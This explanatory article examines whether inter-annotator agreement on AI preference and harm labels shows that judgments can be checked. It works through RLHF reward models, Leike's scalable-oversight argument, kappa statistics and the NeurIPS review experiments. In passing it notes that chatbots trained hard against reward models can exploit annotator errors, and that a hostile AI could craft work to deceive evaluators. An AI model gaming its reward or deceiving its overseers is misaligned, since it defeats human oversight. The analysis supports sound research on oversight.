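# Inter-annotator agreement on preference and harm labels as a measure of checkability

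## Why would agreement between annotators show that a judgment can be checked?

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which people who independently label the same items give them the same labels. Linguists, psychologists and medical researchers use it to judge whether they can rely on a set of labels. In AI development, the annotators are crowdworkers or experts who assess what a model writes. Two kinds of label are central to training chatbots. In a preference comparison, an annotator reads two or more responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A harm label is a judgment of whether, or how far, a prompt or response is harmful or unsafe.

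Annotators often disagree about preference and harm labels. Some writers on AI safety treat the rate of agreement as a sign of how easily anyone could check such judgments. They compare these judgments with mathematical proofs and computer code, where a reader or a program can confirm a right answer. This interpretation matters because many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on people being able to tell good output from bad.

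### From labels to a reward model

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail how the AI company Anthropic collected its labels. Crowdworkers held open-ended typed conversations with a language model. At each of the model's turns, they saw two possible responses and picked one to continue the conversation. Those working on helpfulness asked for advice or help with a task, and chose the more helpful and honest response. Those working on harm did red-teaming, in which they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. Crowdworkers also marked how strong each preference was. The researchers dropped comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The first batch had about 44,000 comparisons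 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that variety and the wisdom of the crowd would serve about as well as a smaller, more carefully validated dataset. They selected workers mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by agreement with others. Each choice between two responses arose in one worker's live conversation, so measuring agreement required someone else to label the same pair afterward.

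An annotator can label harm without comparing responses, by marking a single response as safe or unsafe or rating it on a scale. Bai and colleagues point out that Google's dialogue model LaMDA relied on absolute ratings of this general kind.

Nobody can read every response that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to predict what annotators would say. This reward model (Anthropic's term was "preference model") takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two responses. The model's predicted probability that an annotator will prefer A is

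P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices more probable. If annotators pick A seven times in ten, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether seven in ten annotators firmly prefer A or every annotator wavers and picks A 70% of the time.

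The scores then become the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The chatbot writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. Bai and colleagues found that, for a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, the predicted probabilities matched crowdworkers' choices very well. They also found that the scores became untrustworthy once training had pushed them far above the usual range. Mistakes that annotators tend to make can therefore end up in the chatbot, and training it hard to raise its scores can make them worse.

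Developers can avoid some of this where a machine check exists, meaning that a program such as a proof checker or a test suite computes the verdict without human judgment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) places fully open-ended writing at the opposite end. Such writing often has neither a unique target answer nor a rule-based checker, so its evaluation relies on human preferences or on models that imitate them.

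### What it means for a judgment to be checkable

Checkability is how reliably and easily a judge can tell whether an output meets a stated standard. A judgment can be hard to check because the judge keeps getting it wrong, because getting it right takes too long, or because nobody has stated the standard. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) similarly calls a task fuzzy if its goal is unclear, or if the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it.

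Computer science has an exact model of the favourable case, which a sudoku illustrates. The solver starts with a nine-by-nine grid containing some digits and must fill in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once. Finding the solution can take a long time, because the solver has to try and abandon many candidates. Checking a finished grid takes 27 short inspections (nine rows, nine columns, nine boxes) and a comparison with the original digits.

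The finished grid is a certificate, meaning evidence that anyone can confirm by a fixed and quick procedure. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a certificate. Whether a puzzle like this has a solution is a problem in NP, if the grid may be any size. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve from scratch that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. The essay *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* traces the common intuition that checking is easier than producing to familiarity with problems in NP.

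Two people who check the same sudoku will agree unless one of them makes a mistake, because the answer doesn't depend on their tastes. If one does make a mistake, the other can show it, for example by pointing to a row with two sevens. This may be why some definitions of a verifiable task include agreement. *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (Wei, 2025) lists five properties that make it easier to train an AI on a task, and the first is that "everyone agrees what good solutions are". *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) uses an earlier distinction between crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy tasks, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may disagree.

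If checkability is defined partly by agreement, a task with low agreement is uncheckable by definition, and there is nothing to infer. The more interesting claim is that agreement is evidence of checkability, where checkability means how reliably and with how little effort people can judge the task. A judgment may be reliable without any certificate. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a picture contains a bus, which people do easily even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer correct. Judging which of two responses is better may be similar.

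### Evaluating and generating

This hope is part of a larger claim that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* attributes a version of this view to Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. The claim matters for scalable oversight, which means supervising models accurately as their tasks become harder. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to determine which laws a company has broken from hundreds of pages of records. If checking the answer takes much less skill and time than finding it, people can supervise work they could not have produced themselves. Supervision gains little from the model's ability if the supervisor has to redo the whole job to check the answer.

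Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, built a research plan on this claim. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike proposed that AI systems should generate most alignment research while people concentrate on evaluating it, with help from other AI systems. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike illustrated this help with computer code. Most reviewers can't find every subtle bug in a large program, but they can confirm a bug much more easily if a model identifies the line and an input on which it fails.

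Besides the problems in NP, Leike's 2022 essay supports the general claim with examples such as sport, where spectators can see who is winning although hardly any of them could play at that level, and smartphones, which are easier to compare than to build. Employers, too, must be able to judge their staff with far less effort than the work takes, or promotions and dismissals would be close to random. The exceptions include writing one's own signature, which is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog, which is easier than recognising that some data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

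Academic research is the example closest to the work Leike wanted to automate, and the evidence on it is an agreement rate from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, neither of which knew about the duplication. Of these 882 papers, 203 were accepted by only one committee, so the committees reached the same decision on 77%.

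Leike drew attention to the signal in the experiment, which many people had taken as proof that peer review is noisy. Writing a NeurIPS paper takes at least a few months of full-time work, say more than 1,000 hours, whereas four reviews of three hours each take 12. With roughly a hundredth of the effort, the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. Leike adds that they agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers in the top categories, though that figure seems to consist mostly of papers neither committee rated so highly. Leike calls this "an incredibly high agreement rate", and much higher than the 70 to 80% or so between annotators on OpenAI's own tasks. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because only the 94% figure is above that range. All these figures are raw agreement, the share of items on which two parties gave the same answer, not corrected for agreement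 by chance.

Leike writes that if NeurIPS papers were much harder to evaluate than to write, and reviewers did not tend to agree above chance, that should count as evidence against alignment research being easy to automate. Agreement is therefore a test that evaluation could have failed. Leike thinks the evidence points heavily towards alignment research being easier to evaluate than to produce, but does not claim that passing this test settles the matter. Leike also argues that if it were not easier to evaluate, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who found a solution could not convince anyone else of it.

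The essay's reservations mostly concern conditions that the NeurIPS experiment did not reproduce. Work that a hostile system has designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. A reviewer who is afraid to run a piece of code loses the feedback that makes code easy to test. Any measure of research quality can reward work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike was more optimistic about alignment overall but reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they had been the focus of scalable oversight research for much of 2025.

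Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued more broadly in 2024, without using agreement rates, that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Millidge was answering a common worry that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its grasp of what people want, so that a system which starts out well behaved goes wrong as it improves. Millidge thought the reverse more likely because judging is easier. Reward models are some evidence for this. They are often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large language model, and they work despite receiving little training effort compared with the rest of the system. A judge who is unsure can also play safe by assuming that an unfamiliar outcome is bad, while an agent that has to act must handle its uncertainty far more precisely. Young children also know what they want long before they can get it.

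Millidge's theoretical support comes from computer science, where many results indicate that verifying a proof takes far less work than finding one, and that the gap widens as problems grow. Millidge treats this as a general feature of the world that applies to some extent to values, in that people can usually say whether an imagined situation would be good but have much more trouble finding a way to reach it. How closely judging value resembles checking a proof is contested. Millidge also grants that a system optimising directly against a reward model may find the model's weak points, and leaves open whose values an AI should have. The argument suggests that if people find outcomes easy to judge, and are judging the same thing, two of them should usually reach the same verdict.

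### The inference and its assumptions

Leike uses agreement as evidence without spelling out why it should be evidence. In steps, the reasoning would be:

1. Suppose that a judgment is checkable, so that a competent judge can tell with modest effort whether an output meets the standard.
2. Each judge is then usually right.
3. Judges who are right give the same answer.
4. Two judges therefore usually agree.
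5. If in fact they often disagree, at least one of them is often wrong, which suggests that checking fails, at any rate for those judges with that much time.

A little arithmetic shows what "usually" amounts to. Take a question with two possible answers, and two judges who each answer correctly with probability *p*, whichever answer is right. Suppose that one judge's mistakes have no connection with the other's. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected rate of agreement is

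*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Judges who are right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of items, and judges who are right 80% of the time will agree on only 68%. By the same formula, the 77% agreement at NeurIPS corresponds to committees that are right about 87% of the time, and the annotators' 70 to 80% agreement corresponds to accuracy of roughly 82 to 89%. Under this model, fairly good judges can have a middling rate of agreement. However, the formula gives the same result for *p* and 1 − *p*, so judges who were right 13% of the time would also agree on 77% of items. We therefore need evidence other than agreement to show that the judges do better than guessing.

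Three assumptions hold the reasoning together.

Step 3 fails unless **there is one right answer**, because two judges could otherwise both be right and still differ. In another talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike treats supervising hard tasks as sorting outputs into two classes, with a truth "out there somewhere" that the supervisor usually cannot see. But Leike acknowledges in the same passage that such tasks "might not have one crisp, correct answer".

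The formula assumes that **annotators' errors are independent**. Reading high agreement as accuracy requires the same assumption, since two annotators who fall for the same confident tone will agree and both be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues raise the same concern about research, where people's shared biases make their uncertainties overlap. Inferring frequent error from low agreement depends much less on independence. If two annotators judging the same question are each right on nine items in ten, they can disagree on at most two in ten, regardless of how their errors are related.

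**All judges apply the same standard.** If one annotator takes "better" to mean more accurate and another takes it to mean easier to follow, they will choose differently whenever the more accurate response is harder to read, even if each applies their own standard correctly. Anthropic's instructions did little to prevent this, because they left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" largely to each crowdworker's intuition.

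## How is agreement measured, and what does a given rate mean?

Raw agreement, the share of matching labels, is easy to misread because people who guess also agree some of the time. Two annotators who toss coins to choose the better of two responses will agree on half of the comparisons. Two annotators who each pick 5% of responses at random and call them harmful will agree on about 90%, nearly all of them responses that neither picked. A rate of 80% would therefore be respectable for the preference comparisons but worse than guessing for the harm labels. Leike's comparison of NeurIPS committees (77%) with OpenAI's annotators (70 to 80%) has this problem. The committees rejected most papers, which raises the agreement expected by chance, whereas a choice between two responses is usually close to even.

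### Correcting for chance

The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 for two annotators who sort the same items into categories:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. It equals the product of the two annotators' shares for each label, summed over all labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

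If annotators must choose between two responses shown in random order, with no option to declare a tie, each position should win about half the time, so chance agreement is 50%. Developers have reported raw agreement of 63% and 73% on preference comparisons. At 73%, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, and at 63% it is 0.26.

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement among three or more annotators exceeds chance. It starts with the share of pairs that agree on each item, so if two of three annotators call a response harmful, one pair in three agrees. The average over all items is the observed agreement, and chance agreement is calculated from everyone's labels pooled together. Agreement between pairs is higher than the rate at which all annotators agree, and some papers report only one of the two. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra,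 Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) had two people and a language model label 1,050 responses for harm. All three gave the same label to 90% of the responses, while pairs agreed on 94% on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.72.

Quadratic-weighted kappa is for ordered ratings, such as harmfulness from 1 to 5. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Suppose one annotator uses the ratings 1 to 4 equally often and another rates every item one point higher. Their raw agreement is zero and their ordinary kappa is negative, but their quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.71, because they rank the items identically and differ by only one point on each.

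Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It equals 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement), and the researcher chooses how to score the distance between two labels. It works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, which is useful in crowdsourcing, where each person may label only a small part of the dataset. When two annotators sort every item into simple categories, alpha is usually close to Cohen's kappa.

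James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these and other measures, that scores from different measures are not always comparable. A quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.7 on one dataset is barely comparable to a raw agreement of 70% on another.

### Are "moderate" and "substantial" meaningful?

Researchers often describe kappa values in words. The most common scale comes from a 1977 paper by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They offered no evidence for these boundaries. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* lists them alongside a later version by Douglas Altman, in which "slight" becomes "poor" and "substantial" becomes "good", and notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how the assessment will be used. An agreement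 rate high enough for comparing two chatbots over thousands of prompts may be far too low for deciding whether one response is safe to publish.

The words are also misleading because the meaning of a given kappa depends on the set of items. Suppose two annotators each label 95% of harmful responses and 95% of safe responses correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If half of the responses are harmful, their kappa is 0.81, or "almost perfect". If 5% are harmful, it falls to 0.45, "moderate", and if 1% are harmful, to 0.14, "slight". The annotators are equally skilled in all three cases, and their raw agreement is 90.5% in each.

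The fall in kappa reflects a real problem with the labels, although it is misleading about the annotators who produced them. When only 1% of responses are harmful, each of these annotators will flag about 59 responses in every thousand, and fewer than ten of those will be harmful.

### When one label is rare

Harm labels often have this imbalance, so a small example is worth working through. Two annotators label 100 responses:

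| | Second annotator: safe | Second annotator: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: safe | 90 | 4 |
| First annotator: harmful | 4 | 2 |

Two annotators label 100 responses as safe or harmful and agree on 92. Each calls 94 responses safe and 6 harmful, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06², or about 0.887. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. The raw rate is high because both annotators call the same 90 responses safe. Of the six responses each annotator calls harmful, the other agrees on only two.

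Mishra and colleagues' human annotators had nearly the same raw agreement, 92.6%, but a kappa of 0.66. One marked 161 of the 1,050 responses as harmful and the other marked 103. These totals and the agreement rate imply that both marked 93 of the same responses. The first annotator therefore marked about nine in ten of the responses the second did, plus 68 more. They disagreed mostly about how harmful a response had to be to be marked, which you can see from the full table of counts but not from the raw rate or kappa.

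Some statisticians think kappa understates annotators' reliability when a label is rare. If two people call most items safe because they can see that most items are safe, their label frequencies match because of skill, yet kappa counts the agreement expected from those frequencies as chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* calls the underlying assumption, that annotators always guess, unrealistic.

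One alternative, prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, assumes that chance agreement on two labels is always 50%. Mishra and colleagues report a value of 0.85 on this measure for their human annotators. Another, Kilem Gwet's AC1, sets chance agreement at 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of items to which annotators give one of the two labels. Chance agreement therefore falls as either label becomes rarer. In the example with 100 responses, it is only 11%, and AC1 is 0.91.

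*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) recommends using AC1 routinely. In the study, three evaluators classified 57 medical trials, partly by whether each trial had assigned treatments to individuals or to whole communities. On that question, observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. Zec and colleagues take this as a case where kappa fails. But one evaluator had put all 57 trials in the "individual" category, while the others put four and six in the "community" category. AC1 was high even though the evaluators had not shown that they could agree on any community trial. The 95% confidence interval for kappa ran from −1 to 1, so the data were very weak evidence for or against agreement beyond chance.

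For harm labels, AC1 can be high even when annotators cannot agree on which responses are harmful, which is the failure that matters most. It is safer to report raw agreement, kappa, and the share of one annotator's harmful labels that the other confirms.

### The NeurIPS experiments

The 2021 experiment at NeurIPS shows how much these choices matter. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, give the decisions on all 882 papers that went to two committees. Grouping every kind of acceptance together gives this table:

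| | Second committee accepted | Second committee did not accept |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee did not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 107 + 96 = 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7% of papers. If they had accepted papers at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.230/0.351, or about 0.35, which means the committees disagreed about a third less often than they would have at random. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with 77% if decisions had been random.

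The 580 papers include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these as agreement because authors were more likely to withdraw after bad reviews. Leaving them out, as Huang (2026) does in *The Review Lottery*, raises disagreement to 26.6% and lowers kappa to about 0.31.

According to Huang, the only other direct measurement is the 2014 experiment at the same conference, in which two committees reviewed the same 166 papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on 43. That is a disagreement rate of 25.9% and a kappa of about 0.33. Because the 2014 sample was small, Huang's 95% confidence interval for its disagreement rate is wide, at 19 to 33%, compared with 20 to 26% for 2021. There is no sign that decisions became less consistent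 as the conference grew more than fivefold.

The rare categories give a very different picture. In 2021, one committee or the other chose 51 papers for the top categories, oral presentations and spotlights, but both chose only 3 of them. Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, which is close to a harm label. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, with an overlap of 3. The published counts give the following values, with an even preference comparison for reference:

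| Judgment | Raw agreement | Agreement by chance (kappa's rule) | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 74.1% | 61.3% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Top categories, 2021 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Ethics flag, 2021 | 95.6% | 95.0% | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Even preference comparison | 73.0% | 50.0% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Leike's figure of 94% agreement on top papers therefore shows almost nothing about whether committees can recognise them. Committees that drew the same numbers of papers out of a hat would have done nearly as well. (The experiment's organisers print a disagreement rate of 5.8% for these categories, which would match Leike's 94%, but their table of decisions gives 5.4%.)

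Correcting for chance also reverses Leike's comparison, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, between the committees and OpenAI's annotators. If two annotators choosing between two responses would agree half the time by chance, their 70 to 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.40 to 0.60, above the committees' 0.35. The difference between 0.40 and 0.35 is well within the uncertainty of the NeurIPS result. But each committee decision combined several reviews and a discussion, which should have made it more consistent than one annotator's choice.

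The committees still score higher on AC1, at 0.65 compared with 0.46 for a preference comparison with 73% agreement. Kappa seems the better measure here. NeurIPS accepted roughly a quarter of submissions in both years, so a committee that knew nothing about a paper would still have had good reason to reject it. Agreement that comes from knowing the acceptance rate isn't evidence that anyone can judge research. Leike's more modest point still holds, since the committees did agree more often than they would have by chance.

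### Why the committees disagreed

After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs, who oversee a paper's reviewing and recommend a decision, the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions. The organisers received feedback on 99 of these 203 papers. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

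The written comments mostly described three situations. Sometimes one committee was a little more generous, which one area chair called "noise on the decision frontier". Sometimes experts disagreed about how valuable a contribution was or how serious its limitations were. In other cases, one committee found an important problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or very similar earlier work.

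These situations have different implications for checkability. A missed error in a proof is a failure of checking, which a more careful reviewer could have caught. Reviewers might still disagree about the value of a contribution however long they spent on it. A borderline paper may reveal little about either problem, because any cut-off will separate some papers of nearly equal merit. If we count the two committees as agreeing whenever a small shift in one committee's decision would have brought them into line, disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

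The survey is too limited to show how common each situation was. Chairs from both committees replied for only 18 papers, and those who replied may have been unusually diligent. Authors may also have affected the results, because for 50 papers they responded only to the committee that had given the higher scores, although just two of those papers were accepted.

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to divide each reviewer's score into the quality on which reviewers agreed, the reviewer's general tendency to score high or low, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After the general tendency was removed, about half of the remaining variation was specific to one reviewer's view of one paper. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but the model can't separate a considered difference of opinion from a careless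 reading or a bad day.

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the 2021 reviews, suggests that reviewers often just notice different things. It used a language model to divide the reviews of 298 accepted papers into individual claims. Only 34% of reviewers' claims had a counterpart in the other committee's reviews, even with loose matching, and 81% of the issues were raised by only one reviewer. Two committees can therefore reach the same decision for largely different reasons, or reach different decisions without contradicting each other on any particular point.

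### From agreement to accuracy

Kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond chance, but not how often they are right. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires a model of how annotators make mistakes. In the simplest model, already applied to the NeurIPS committees, two judges each choose correctly between two answers with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent.

Its formula for the expected agreement *A* can be rewritten as

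*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = ½ + ½(2*p* − 1)².

If the judges do better than guessing, we can solve this for *p*:

*p* = ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1)).

For a balanced choice, 2*A* − 1 is the same as kappa, so κ = (2*p* − 1)². The quantity 2*p* − 1 is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. Squaring it makes it smaller, so moderate agreement can come from fairly accurate judges:

| Raw agreement | Kappa | Accuracy of each judge under the model | Highest possible average accuracy |
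|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | about 0.76 | 0.815 |
| 73% | 0.46 | about 0.84 | 0.865 |
| 94% | 0.88 | about 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last column assumes only that each question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is right. So whenever two judges disagree, one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 27 questions in 100, they make at least 27 mistakes in their 200 answers, so their average accuracy can't exceed 86.5%. The agreement rate alone sets no useful lower limit on accuracy, because both judges might be wrong on every question they agree on.

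The accuracy figures derived from the model assume that the judges make independent mistakes and share a standard. They also assume that both judges are equally accurate, that they are equally good at recognising either answer, and that all the questions are equally hard.

For a given agreement rate, the judges' average accuracy is about the same whether or not they are equally accurate. Agreement of 73% could come from two judges who are each right 84% of the time, or from one who is always right and one who is right 73% of the time, for an average of 86.5%.

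Unequal difficulty matters much more. Suppose that 46% of comparisons are so clear that everyone gets them right, and the other 54% are so hard that everyone guesses. Two judges will agree on all the clear comparisons and half of the hard ones, which again makes 73%. But their average accuracy is now 73%, not 84%. If the two responses in a hard comparison are almost equally good, a wrong choice does little harm, but if one contains a serious error that nobody can find, the judges are failing where people most need them.

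The model can also be badly wrong when one answer is much more common. Committees that accepted NeurIPS papers at random would have agreed on about 65% of them, and the formula would give them an accuracy of 77%, so the 87% it gives for the real committees is not a sound estimate of how well they judged papers. The model uses a single accuracy for papers that deserve acceptance and papers that deserve rejection, but a committee that rejects most papers by default will be right more often about the second kind.

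If judges make mistakes independently, the majority of three who are each right 84% of the time will be right about 93% of the time. Agreement between individuals can therefore understate how reliable a panel would be. James describes a separate measure, k-rater reliability, for labels that combine several people's answers. Voting does much less to correct mistakes that the judges share.

Judges can share mistakes, so a claim that they are accurate needs evidence besides their agreement. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree simply by counting each paper's references. To look for outside evidence, they compared the 2014 review scores with citations seven years later. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers, but among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were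 good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations measure quality imperfectly, and accepted papers cover a narrower range of scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

Liu and colleagues tested the link between agreement and correctness more directly. For 101 papers from the 2021 experiment, they had a language model check reviewers' criticisms against the text of the paper. Criticisms that both committees had made were no more likely to pass this check than criticisms that only one had made. This is evidence against treating agreement as a sign of accuracy, but the check used the final versions of the papers. Authors may have been especially likely to fix problems that both committees had raised, which would have made correct criticisms look false.

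## How often do people agree on which response is better?

When annotators choose between two responses and ties don't count, published rates of agreement mostly fall between 63% and 81%. Guessing would give 50%. Many of the rates outside this range come from studies that offered more options or counted ties as answers. The rate also depends on whether the study compared two annotators, two researchers, or one of each.

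### The early rates

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to train language models on people's choices. Annotators from the company Scale AI saw four possible continuations of a story and picked the happiest, or saw four summaries of a Reddit post and picked the best. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. Two of the paper's authors agreed on 62% of the stories and 61% of the summaries, while two annotators agreed on 38% of the stories and 46% of the summaries.

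The paper gives conflicting figures for how often authors agreed with annotators. The main text gives 38% for stories and 46% for summaries, but an appendix table lists those as the figures for pairs of annotators, and gives author-annotator agreement as 44% for stories and 38% for summaries. The table is probably more reliable, since it lists all three kinds of pair with margins of error (up to 5 points).

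Ziegler and colleagues expected people to disagree often even when they understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent, because many of the options were so similar. This made quality control harder, since an annotator who often differed from the authors might still be doing careful work.

OpenAI's next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), took more care with its annotators. The researchers gave them paid training, told them which summary the researchers had chosen on some practice items and why, and kept only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators now chose between two summaries, and the researchers left out any comparison on which someone was indifferent. Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). In the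 larger set of comparisons used for training, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time.

The margins of error overlap, and the project had selected annotators partly for agreeing with researchers, so the results don't show that annotators understood the researchers' standard better than the researchers did.

The rate also depended on which summaries people were comparing. Researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% when one came from a model and the other from a person. When they had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) advises caution about the 95% figure. Two people who have discussed a comparison are no longer judging it independently, and one may have deferred to the other.

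Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) moved from summaries to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers were making. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, introduced InstructGPT. Annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, and each ranking supplied a comparison for every pair of responses. The annotators whose rankings trained the model agreed with each other 72.6% of the time (±1.5). A second group, whose labels were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time (±1.3).

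The second group had the higher rate, although only the first had to pass a screening test. The test selected people for their sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their ability to spot harmful responses, neither of which would obviously make them agree more about ordinary requests.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, and they called this poor compared with the two OpenAI projects. Anthropic had not selected crowdworkers for agreement, and the comparisons covered both helpfulness and harm. The sample was only about 320 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues suspected it was unrepresentative because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. However, excluding ties and the weakest preferences should have raised the agreement rate.

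Some of the disagreement probably came from crowdworkers not checking the responses. Bai and colleagues had told them that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken links, even though they could have found the problem by clicking.

### Newer datasets

MultiPref is a public dataset of about 10,000 response pairs, mostly to requests from real users. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used it to train reward models, each pair has labels from two crowdworkers and two experts (people with a graduate degree in the relevant field). Annotators could say that one response was clearly or slightly better, or that the two were tied. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators per pair rated each response separately from 1 to 5, so their preferences must be inferred from the difference between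 the two ratings.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. They attribute most of the disagreement to differences in what people wanted from a response, not to mistakes.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, show how agreement varies with the kind of task. They recruited 16 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, all of whom had passed a test on pairs where one response was plainly better. Four of them labelled each of 1,752 pairs, taking about three minutes per pair. The agreement rate is how often one annotator's answer matched the most common answer among the other three:

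| Task | Agreement with the other three annotators |
|---|---|
| Reasoning over numerical data | 74.3% |
| Extracting information from a text | 73.8% |
| Answering a question from a supplied text | 71.9% |
| Fact checking | 71.0% |
| Rewriting | 69.9% |
| Classification | 69.8% |
| Writing something new | 66.3% |
| Summarising | 63.4% |
| Combining several documents | 62.8% |
| Brainstorming | 62.6% |
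| Answering a question without a supplied text | 59.5% |
| All tasks | 67.0% |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the pattern to verifiability. Tasks near the top tend to have answers that are easy to verify, while responses to tasks near the bottom can differ in content, detail and tone, which people weigh differently. The last task fits this explanation less well, since one of its examples, whether tomatoes contain MSG, has a factual answer. But if both responses answer it correctly, the annotator has to choose on other grounds. This may also be why agreement reaches only 74% on numerical questions.

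A deep-research report is a long document that an AI system writes after searching the web and combining what it finds. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on 5,651 pairs of these reports, in Chinese and English. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, read each pair and had to choose one report over the other. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on a pair.

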